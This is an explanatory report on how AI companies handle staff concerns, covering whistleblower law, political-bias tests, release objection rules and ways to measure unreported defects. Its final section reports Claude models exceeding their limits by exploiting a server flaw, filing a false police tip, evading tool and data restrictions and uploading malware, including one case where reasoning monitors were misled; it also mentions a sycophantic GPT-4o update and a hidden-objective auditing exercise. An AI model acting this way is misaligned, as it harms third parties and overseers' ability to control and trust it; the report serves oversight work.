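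The Institute found several other gaps. The law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them as red-teamers and evaluators. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. If she reports an honest but weak suspicion and loses her anonymity, she could have no claim under this part of the law. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial to a business with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee may be a better deterrent, because she could win damages and a court order.

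In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and AIWI founder Koch object that the law relies on employees to report specific dangers that companies need not disclose before harm occurs. They also regret that legislators removed protection for outside evaluators at the last minute. But the law does give some employees a right, new in California, to report a grave danger even if it breaks no law.

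### Europe and the proposed federal law

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, including contractors, job applicants, former employees and shareholders, as OpenAI acknowledges in the European appendix to its policy. Companies have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, which is slower than California's monthly updates. People who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report did not lead to timely action or the public faces imminent danger.

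According to Longterm Wiki, the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and people who report breaches of the AI Act have explicit protection from August 2026. Ganz and Koch suggested that American staff might take their concerns to Europe if they had no expert alternative at home.

A political slant is somewhat more likely to count in Europe, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. One missing joke would be hard to fit into that definition, but a tester might have a case if the model gave millions of voters false information about one party.

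US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. AIWI describes it as an attempt to cover safety concerns that existing whistleblower laws don't, particularly outside California. Congress had not enacted it by late January 2026. Existing federal protection has gaps. For example, the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation doesn't apply to someone who reports only inside the company, because that law requires a report to the SEC.

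### What AI companies have published

AIWI began its campaign for published policies in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories. One company, which The Information did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. By the end of January 2026, two of the six companies in the campaign had published a substantial policy:

| Company | What it had published | Whether staff could report a political slant anonymously |
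|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A 13-page general policy | Yes, if the slant could cause harm |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Not under that policy |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI | Nothing, or fragments | Unclear |

OpenAI's policy lists "unsafe, biased, or misleading outputs that could cause harm" among the safety concerns that staff may raise. A tester can therefore report biased outputs through the Integrity Line, even though California law doesn't require the company to accept such reports. The policy also covers contractors.

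But the two-day acknowledgement and 30-day update appear only in OpenAI's procedure for misconduct. For a safety concern, Compliance promises to follow up and to say when its review has finished. In this review, which OpenAI doesn't consider a formal investigation, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can escalate the concern to senior leaders or a board committee.

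This procedure works well for defects that testers have kept to themselves, because it informs someone who can act on them. It helps less when managers have already overruled a tester's warning. If the managers knew about the slant and chose to launch, Compliance may conclude that the decision was theirs to make and close the case.

AIWI judged that OpenAI had fully or partly adopted eight of its 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when it received them. AIWI found no appeals process, no explicit promise of monthly updates and no commitment to tell the board each quarter about the reports received. OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down. AIWI also warned that a company's promises may not be legally enforceable, so an employee with a serious concern should see an independent lawyer before reporting it.

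Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three ways for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A concern about a model's political slant seems to belong in the general forum, which Anthropic doesn't describe as anonymous. Unpublished policies cover other kinds of misconduct. AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing its reporting policy without a scandal forcing it to, and for promising internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy.

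The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed companies about their policies and published some of the answers in *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025). One company said its whistleblowing staff needed management's approval before starting an investigation. Another said its staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without permission. These are the companies' own accounts, and an employee might describe the same process differently.

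The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) also scored the policies. For provisions specific to AI safety, it gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind 9, OpenAI 7 and the other five companies 0. OpenAI scored 0 for protecting people who report that the company has deceived regulators or suppressed safety results. Google DeepMind had not published its policy, so its high score suggests that the scores depended partly on what companies told the Institute. The scores predate the publication of Anthropic's policy and the revision of OpenAI's.

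AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at the leading companies, and a large share did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using it. A former employee said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. A company can easily avoid that problem by training everyone.

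People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may trust their employers less than their colleagues do. AIWI also doesn't say how many interviews it held. Ganz and Koch report from an AIWI survey that every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns, but they don't say how many people answered either.

AIWI has since designed a longer survey with Coventry University for staff at six laboratories, and plans to publish a report. The AIWI survey page shows how hard it is to combine anonymity with checks on who is answering. The organisers promise "no metadata collection", but also say they monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. These statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous employee could reasonably decide not to respond.

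### Evidence from other industries

In 2020, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies in the largest study of internal reporting. Their main result, quoted on AIWI's campaign page, is that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. A manager who sees reports double after opening a new channel therefore shouldn't assume that conduct has got worse.

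The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since a well-run company may both encourage staff to speak up and break fewer laws. The reports also came through general-purpose hotlines, which mostly receive complaints about people and money. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of reports about faults in AI models.

Beri and Baker looked at individual whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. For each case they filled in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Because some facts were missing, they gave many results as ranges:

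| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their careers | 43–57% |
| Feared retaliation beforehand | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Faced social pressure against reporting | 47–77% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisations, but at least 83 per cent made their final report to an outsider. This is consistent with people turning to outsiders when internal reports fail, although some may have planned to do so all along. Two of the four people who sought anonymity later lost it.

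These percentages would be a bad guide to what happens to an ordinary tester. The lists contain well-known people, and someone who stays anonymous is less likely to become well known, so Beri and Baker think 13 per cent understates how many whistleblowers want anonymity. Cases involving retaliation also make better news stories, so they are probably overrepresented among famous cases. Neither list would include an employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the fault, or anyone who noticed wrongdoing and kept quiet.

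Two figures that AIWI quotes from the SEC have a similar problem. People who had first reported internally made up three-quarters of successful whistleblowers in 2021, but 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases. The gap could mean that reporting internally adds risk, but the figures describe different groups, and a company can hardly retaliate over a complaint it doesn't know about. The figures are a stronger reason to be cautious about signing an internal report than to avoid making an anonymous one.

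The best-known example of a channel that people use routinely comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

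The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national safety reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which could not punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System are confidential at first. The pilot puts her name on a detachable strip, so NASA's analysts can telephone her with questions. They then return the strip to her as a receipt and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database.

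The receipt gives her limited immunity. If the FAA later discovers that she broke a rule, it may record the violation but will not fine her or suspend her licence. This applies only if she filed the report within ten days and the violation was unintentional. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and she loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities.

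An AI company could copy several of these features. An outside organisation could receive signed reports, question the testers and pass on only the faults, which would solve the problem of abandoned mailboxes. If several companies used the same organisation, a tester at one might learn about a fault that staff at another had already found. The company could also promise not to punish a tester who broke a minor rule while discovering a fault, for example by using a version of the model that she wasn't supposed to have.

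The immunity itself would help a tester less than it helps a pilot. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude fears a definite penalty, which the FAA can waive. A tester who reports a political slant has broken no rule. She fears what her colleagues will think of her, and immunity from her employer wouldn't change that.

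## Making awkward checks routine and acting on objections

A tester who asks a model for jokes about two party leaders may have to explain why she was asking. If the company makes the same request before every release, she doesn't have to. The result appears without anyone's name in a table beside the maths and coding scores. Orzach's theory also supports this arrangement, because the company commits itself to disclosing the result before anyone knows what it is.

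OpenAI and Anthropic both published standing tests of political bias in late 2025.

### OpenAI's 500 questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural subjects such as parenting. The five questions on each topic range from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The angriest conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

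Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI wrote reference answers to check the grader, and even those didn't score zero.

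The worst scores among OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused little bias, but angry ones caused more, especially when they were liberal rather than conservative. An employee who had discovered this alone, at a company where most people are liberal, might have had to defend her motives.

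OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations are not about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75 per cent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share is similar for ChatGPT, OpenAI's estimate means fewer than one political answer in 575 showed signs of bias. Even at a rate just below 0.01 per cent of all answers, a service that gives a billion answers a day could produce nearly 100,000 biased ones daily.

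### Anthropic's paired requests

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that compares how a model responds to requests from opposing political perspectives on the same issue. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories. It could therefore catch a problem very like the missing joke.

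Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair for even-handedness, which means similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The grader also records how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, which Anthropic regarded as about equal. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. The comparison wasn't perfectly fair, because Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the other models with theirs, and it had found that a system prompt can noticeably change the result.

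Anthropic now repeats the test for new models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests to persuade the user and to write humorous stories that argue a political position. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Later that month Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5 as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

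*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), from a machine-run news site, reports that three Claude 5.5 models scored 99 per cent for even-handedness in October. The site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run. It tried 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own on two of the models, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged between 34 and 36 of them even-handed. With only 36 pairs, even a perfect result would be compatible with a model that treats 8 per cent of such pairs unevenly.

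### Who decides what counts as fair

A high overall score can hide serious faults. Anthropic's test averages nine pairs per topic, so a model could fail every pair on abortion and immigration, pass everything else and still score 98.7 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that it counted all pairs equally, although voters care about some topics far more than others. A company should therefore give its release managers the results for each topic.

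Graders also disagree about what counts as even-handed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the same verdict on 92 per cent of individual pairs, compared with the 85 per cent agreement that Anthropic saw among people in a similar exercise. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one answer, though polite and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked. A user who asked for an essay and instead received only a remark that the issue was complex would probably agree with Claude.

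Users may not agree with either grader. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, described a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias. Its list of five faults amounts to a working definition, but the faults mostly concern how a model talks about politics, so they could miss a model that is courteous to everyone but gets facts wrong in one party's favour.

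Treating both sides alike isn't always right, either. If one side's claim is false, equally strong essays for both may mislead the reader. OpenAI expects balance only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so someone has to decide whether doubts about an election result or a vaccine qualify. An employee who proposes adding or removing such a topic reveals about as much of her politics as a tester who complains. The social risk has moved to the meeting where staff design the test. This is an improvement, because the meeting happens once and the test can run before every release, but staff may still avoid the topics that most need testing.

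The company can reduce this risk by getting its topics from elsewhere. OpenAI used party platforms. A company could also use polls on which issues matter to voters, or let outside groups with opposing politics nominate 20 topics each. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations from across the political spectrum. Staff could also nominate topics anonymously. The high-scoring defects in the company's own ranking should go on the list automatically.

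Both tests examine written answers and concentrate on American politics, so they would miss some awkward defects, such as Gemini's images of popes or a model that lectures users about abortion only in Polish. Engineers may also train a model until it does well on the listed topics without making it any fairer on others. A company should keep some questions secret from the people who train the model, replace a share of them each year, and let testers continue exploring.

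### The federal order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it described diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. Among its examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking the principles may have to pay to remove its model. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its bias results as the administration was intensifying its campaign.

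The order changed which findings are awkward. A Google tester who found Gemini's images of popes today could describe them as a threat to government contracts. That would give her a respectable motive, which lowers *C* in the earlier inequality, and give her manager a commercial reason to act, which raises *p*.

Other reports may have become harder to make. A tester who finds that a model gives worse medical advice to people with typically Black names is reporting inaccurate answers, which the order doesn't protect. But she may expect a nervous manager to take her report as a request for the kind of adjustment the government has condemned. Written evidence of a slant in either direction is also more of a risk to a company that has promised a customer neutrality, so its lawyers may prefer that testers raise such problems in person instead of filing a ticket.

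The order covers only what federal agencies buy, and it can't change what a tester's colleagues think of her. A company that sells to the government should rescore its list of defects and ask the raters separately about colleagues and managers.

### What OpenAI changed after GPT-4o

A standing test only helps with faults someone has thought of. For the rest, testers have to object, and the company has to take their objections seriously. OpenAI overruled its testers when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, and a week later it promised several changes. The most important was to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when users in a trial liked the model.

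By late 2026 OpenAI had visibly kept the promises that involve publishing or measuring something:

| Promise in May 2025 | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | GPT-5's system card reported sycophancy scores in August 2025 |
| Measure how well models follow the Model Spec | The political-bias test of October 2025 |
| Explain smaller updates and their known limitations | A system card for an update to ChatGPT in August 2026 |
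| Approve a model's behaviour explicitly at each launch | Safety reviews between stages of release, but little about personality |
| Give more weight to spot checks | None that outsiders can check |
| Let qualitative signals block a launch | No known case |

The sycophancy test filled a gap, and GPT-5's main model scored almost two-thirds lower on it than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers a change of ChatGPT's default model, which the company might once have explained in a few lines of release notes.

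OpenAI doesn't seem to have named any launch that it stopped or delayed because of testers' impressions. This is weak evidence that it broke the promise, because companies rarely announce products they decide not to release. OpenAI could show whether it kept the promise, without revealing any secrets, by publishing each year how many times testers objected to a release with good scores and how many of those releases it changed, delayed or cancelled.

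### Staff who think unreleased models are unsafe

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She had more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought companies should stop training new models. People also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use. Employees told her they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

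OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

Laboratory staff were arguing with one another, and Anthropic's alignment lead had written under his own name in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. But warning about powerful AI is respectable at companies whose chief executives do it too, and the same employees might not readily report that a model mocks one religion.

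Mills probably knew who the sources were, but readers didn't, and presumably neither did their employers. Someone may speak freely in a meeting and still refuse to be quoted in the press, so we can't infer much from the sources' anonymity about how safe they feel at work. Their anonymity does limit what anyone can do with their warnings, because an executive who wanted to act on the article wouldn't know whom to ask for a transcript. Readers also can't tell how many of the sources had used the models. Some of them worked outside the companies, and two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the thousands the two companies employ.

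### Managers who don't hear, and critics who don't mean it

These employees fear what researchers who study failing IT projects call the "deaf effect", in which a decision maker ignores or overrules a report of serious trouble and carries on. In an experiment published in 2006, Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson asked people to decide whether to continue a project after receiving bad news about it. When the messenger seemed credible, participants found the news more relevant, saw more risk and were less willing to continue. Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur later found that decision makers paid more attention to a messenger they saw as a partner than to one they saw as an opponent.

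Both results are discouraging for a tester with a politically awkward finding. Colleagues who suspect her of partisanship will think her less credible, and a manager a few days from launch may well see her as an opponent. But these were experiments with imaginary projects, and managers who overrule a tester sometimes consider the objection first. OpenAI's managers, for example, weighed the complaints about GPT-4o before rejecting them.

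Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the plan whatever she believes. This protects her reputation, because colleagues can't infer her opinions from what she says in that role. But it may also weaken her arguments. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups that contained one of three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions to the problem. A devil's advocate helped less even when the group knew that she really held the view she had to defend. In another study Nemeth published that year, people who faced a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for what they already believed.

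A devil's advocate may still be better than no critic. In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that people generally made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

Assigning a tester to act as critic makes it less risky for them to object, but it also makes others less likely to listen. Evidence can partly make up for the lost credibility. If a model refuses 71 jokes about one leader and 12 about the other, it makes little difference whether the person presenting the figures is sincere. A company can therefore assign people to look for awkward faults, but an assigned critic who has only an impression to offer is unlikely to change a manager's mind.

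### A rule for when testers and metrics disagree

Toyota's factories offer a useful model. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, which calls a team leader while the line keeps moving. The line stops only if they can't deal with the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point. An AI company could treat objections to a release in much the same way:

1. Any tester may object, by name or through the anonymous channel. She must describe what to try, but she doesn't have to prove anything or propose a fix.
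2. The release manager answers in writing within two working days. She may order a test, change the model, or release it anyway and give a reason.
3. If she doesn't answer in time, the release waits until she does.
4. If she decides to release the model anyway, a senior person who doesn't work on it must agree.
5. The company keeps the objection in the tester's own words, the scores, the answer, the names of those who decided, and what they expect users to report.
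6. A month after release, someone outside the team compares that prediction with what happened.

The tester's own words matter because a summary can make a serious objection sound mild, as reportedly happened to Google's reviewers with Bard. The prediction also protects managers from being judged in hindsight, since it records what they reasonably expected.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday. Users in a trial prefer it to the old one by 56 per cent to 44, and it scores 98 per cent on political even-handedness. On Monday three of the 14 testers object that it is "preachy with religious people", but none of them has saved an example.

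On Tuesday the release manager orders a test. An evaluator writes 100 requests from parents who want help planning a child's week, and makes two versions of each, one where the child goes to church on Sunday and one where the child goes to a chess club. The model adds unrequested advice about letting children make up their own minds in 34 of the church versions and 11 of the chess versions. The gap is 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The political test had missed the fault because it consists of questions about policies rather than everyday requests like these.

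Engineers change the model's instructions on Wednesday. The evaluator reruns the requests and gets 13 and 10. The company releases the model on Friday as planned and adds the 100 pairs to its standing tests, so no future tester will have to raise the subject.

If the first result had been 14 and 11, the manager would have had no good evidence of a fault. She could have released the model, told the testers why and predicted that complaints about religion wouldn't rise. If those complaints then doubled, the company would know that its test was too narrow and that it should listen more carefully to those three testers next time.

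### The case against a tester's veto

The rule lets testers demand an answer, but it doesn't let them stop a release that a manager is determined to make. A veto would have stopped the GPT-4o update, but it would also have stopped many good releases. Suppose each of 20 testers independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a good model. If one objection were enough to block a release, testers would block about 64 per cent of good models. Requiring three objections would cut that to about 8 per cent, but a cautious tester would again be waiting to see whether two colleagues spoke up.

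Delay hurts users as well as the company, because users keep using the old model with all its faults. Some users disliked the less flattering GPT-5, and a tester who sincerely found it cold could have used a veto to keep GPT-4o in service.

People could also use a veto strategically. An engineer might block a rival team's model, and a partisan might withhold her approval until the company moved the model's answers on immigration closer to her views. Even an honest objector could veto every release if she agreed with those of Mills's sources who want all training to stop.

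A veto might even make testers less likely to speak up, because using it would carry more social risk than filing an ordinary report, and managers would have a reason to choose testers who rarely object. A company that wants to give its testers more power could instead let any three of them delay a release by two extra working days, once per model, with only an outside recipient knowing their names. A mistaken or malicious objection would then delay the release by two working days at most.

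## Checking whether silence means the model is sound

A rule for handling objections only helps if somebody objects. Suppose ten testers use a model for two weeks and none reports a political slant. The model may be fair, but how sure the release manager can be of that depends largely on how many of the ten would have told her if they had noticed a slant.

### Ten silent testers

Suppose that, judging by earlier models, there is a 30 per cent chance that this one is slanted. If it is, each tester has a 50 per cent chance of noticing, whatever the others notice. Let *r* be the share of testers who report a slant once they have noticed it. Each tester then has a 0.5*r* chance of reporting a slanted model, and the chance that all ten say nothing about it is

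*q = (1 − 0.5r)¹⁰*

Assume that nobody reports a slant that isn't there, so a fair model always produces silence. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is slanted, given that all ten testers were silent, is

*0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7)*

| Testers who report what they notice | Chance of silence if the model is slanted | Chance of a slant, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
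| 20% | 35% | 13% |
| 5% | 78% | 25% |

The manager sees the same empty list in every row. In the first row she can almost rule out a slant, but in the last she knows little more than she did before testing began. More testers would help, but slowly. To get the chance of a slant down to 1 per cent, she needs silence from eight testers if 80 per cent of testers report what they notice, and from 149 if only 5 per cent do.

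These figures are still too optimistic if testers share the same fears. Suppose the manager thinks her team is equally likely to be open, with a reporting rate of 80 per cent, or frightened, with a rate of 5 per cent. The average rate is 42.5 per cent. If each tester reported independently at that rate, silence would cut the chance of a slant to about 4 per cent. But if they are all open or all frightened together, the chance is still 14 per cent after silence. Testers often share a fear because they have the same manager and read the same news, and some are waiting for each other to go first.

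Shared blind spots have a similar effect. Suppose that if the model has a slant, there is a one-in-five chance that it appears only in Polish, which nobody on the team speaks. Even if 80 per cent of testers report what they notice, there is still an 8 per cent chance of a slant when nobody reports one. Adding a thousand testers who don't speak Polish would lower that only to 7.9 per cent.

### Planting defects

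The manager can estimate *r* by putting known faults into the model and counting the reports. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed something similar for ordinary software in the early 1970s. If testers find half the errors planted in a program, they have probably found about half the real ones too. Airports test security staff in much the same way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

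An AI company can plant a fault by adding a line to the instructions of the version its staff use. It should plant several that are about equally easy to notice but not equally awkward to mention. With 40 testers, the results might look like this:

| Planted defect | Testers who received a faulty answer | Testers who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off long tables | 24 | 18 |
| Praises weak business plans | 22 | 11 |
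| Refuses jokes about one party's leader | 20 | 3 |

The middle column comes from the company's logs. Of the testers who saw each fault on their screens, 75 per cent reported the broken tables and 15 per cent reported the missing jokes. With only 20 people, the true rate for the jokes could be from about 5 to 36 per cent.

The company can judge silence by dividing the reports of each fault by all 40 testers, which gives 45 per cent for the tables and 7.5 per cent for the jokes. These figures replace 0.5*r* in the formula. If ten such testers say nothing, a 30 per cent chance of broken tables falls to 0.1 per cent, while a 30 per cent chance of a slant falls only to 16 per cent. This calculation doesn't require the manager to know whether the other testers missed the fault or kept quiet about it. If she wants to get more faults reported, she can find out by revealing the planted faults afterwards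 and asking everyone, anonymously, which ones they had noticed.

In 2025 Anthropic planted a defect on a larger scale. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three teams found it. But finding it was their job, so the exercise measured their skill, not their willingness to mention something awkward.

Planting a politically awkward fault means deceiving staff about a sensitive subject. The company should tell them beforehand that it sometimes plants faults, without saying when, and should never record who failed to report one. It shouldn't plant anything that could hurt someone who relies on the answer, such as bad medical advice, or anything that insults a colleague's religion. A tester who reports the missing jokes may be taking a real social risk for the sake of an experiment, so her report should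 go to someone outside the team, who quickly tells her that the fault was planted.

The announcement itself gives testers who find a real slant a respectable way to bring it up, since they can say "I assumed this was one of yours". That is good for the company, but the measured rate will be higher than the rate before the announcement. A screenshot of a planted slant could also reach a newspaper, and few readers would believe the explanation. Someone outside the product team should keep a list of the planted faults and confirm before release that engineers have removed them all.

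### Comparing two sets of answers or finds

A company that doesn't want to deceive anyone can randomly assign 100 testers to answer questions under their names and another 100 to answer the same questions anonymously. Suppose 4 per cent of the named group and 16 per cent of the anonymous group say that the model is unfair to one political side, while 30 and 31 per cent say that it freezes. About a quarter of the people who would make the political complaint anonymously would then sign it. The true share may be lower, since some critics will distrust the promise of anonymity and hide their opinion in both groups. Garbled responses would protect them better but need more people. With only ten testers in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

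The company can also compare what its staff reported with what outsiders found. Suppose outside testers find 30 ordinary defects and 20 awkward ones. Staff had already reported 20 of the ordinary ones (67 per cent) but only two of the awkward ones (10 per cent). At the ordinary rate, they would have reported about 13 of the awkward defects, so about 11 reports are missing.

This comparison measures the shortfall but doesn't explain it. Staff may have kept quiet about the other awkward defects, or they may never have asked the model about politics. Searching the logs for faulty answers helps distinguish these explanations. Fear is a plausible explanation if staff received answers containing 15 of the 18 unreported awkward defects. If they received answers containing only two, the company mostly needs testers who try different things.

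Outsiders must test the same version of the model at the same time as staff. If they test later, engineers may already have fixed faults that staff reported, and the company will undercount the faults its staff caught. Public complaints after release have this weakness. People are also more eager to post about a model's political slant than about a broken table, so public complaints may include subtler political faults that staff could simply have failed to notice.

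### Estimating how many defects remain

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching another batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This is capture-recapture estimation. In 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories applied it to software inspections, treating each reviewer's list of faults as a catch. With two lists, the estimated total is

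*N = (first list × second list) / faults on both lists*

Suppose staff in the earlier example had reported 24 ordinary defects, including the 20 that outsiders also found. The estimated total is 24 × 30 / 20, or 36. The two groups have found 34 different defects between them, so about two remain to be found. Now suppose staff had reported three awkward defects, including the two that outsiders also found. The estimated total is 3 × 20 / 2, or 30. The groups have found 21 of these, so about nine remain.

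The second estimate is very uncertain, because one more match would have lowered it from 30 to 20 and one fewer would have raised it to 60. Lionel Briand and colleagues found in 2000 that, with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough for software and that it could badly underestimate the total. The method also assumes that every defect is equally easy to find and that one group's finds don't affect the other's. Both groups tend to find the obvious faults, which makes the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low. If outsiders concentrate on the subjects that staff avoid, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. Estimating awkward and ordinary defects separately reduces both problems.

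It is harder to tell whether two reviewers have found the same defect in a model than in software, where a fault usually has a place in the code. "Preachy about abortion" and "lectures Catholics" could describe one defect or two, and the answer can change the estimate a great deal.

### Searching the logs

All these methods estimate what people aren't reporting. A company can also search its records of what the model did for signs of defects in the model, which doesn't depend on anyone volunteering a concern.

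Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Most of the cases were found in a transcript review that began in July, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

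In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

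Outsiders can't tell from the October report how common such behaviour was. Rijo pointed out that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs affected. The company was also still searching.

A search can also miss incidents. In September Anthropic (2026) described its search for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August, while collecting files for METR, staff found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

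Those four incidents served as planted defects, because Anthropic knew that a good search should find them. Finding all four is encouraging but not conclusive. A search that misses half of such cases would still find all four one time in 16, and Anthropic may have designed this search with those four in mind.

The company also tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the three incidents it had studied most closely. The monitors would have missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted that reasoning as correct.

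Sometimes nobody has sent the relevant records for review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off the filters and the logging of flagged messages for about 50,000 contractors. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so anyone looking for it later had to search the raw transcripts. Monitoring can also cover only part of a model's use. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 per cent of its internal use of Claude Code instead of 10 per cent. Anthropic has since introduced more thorough monitoring, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

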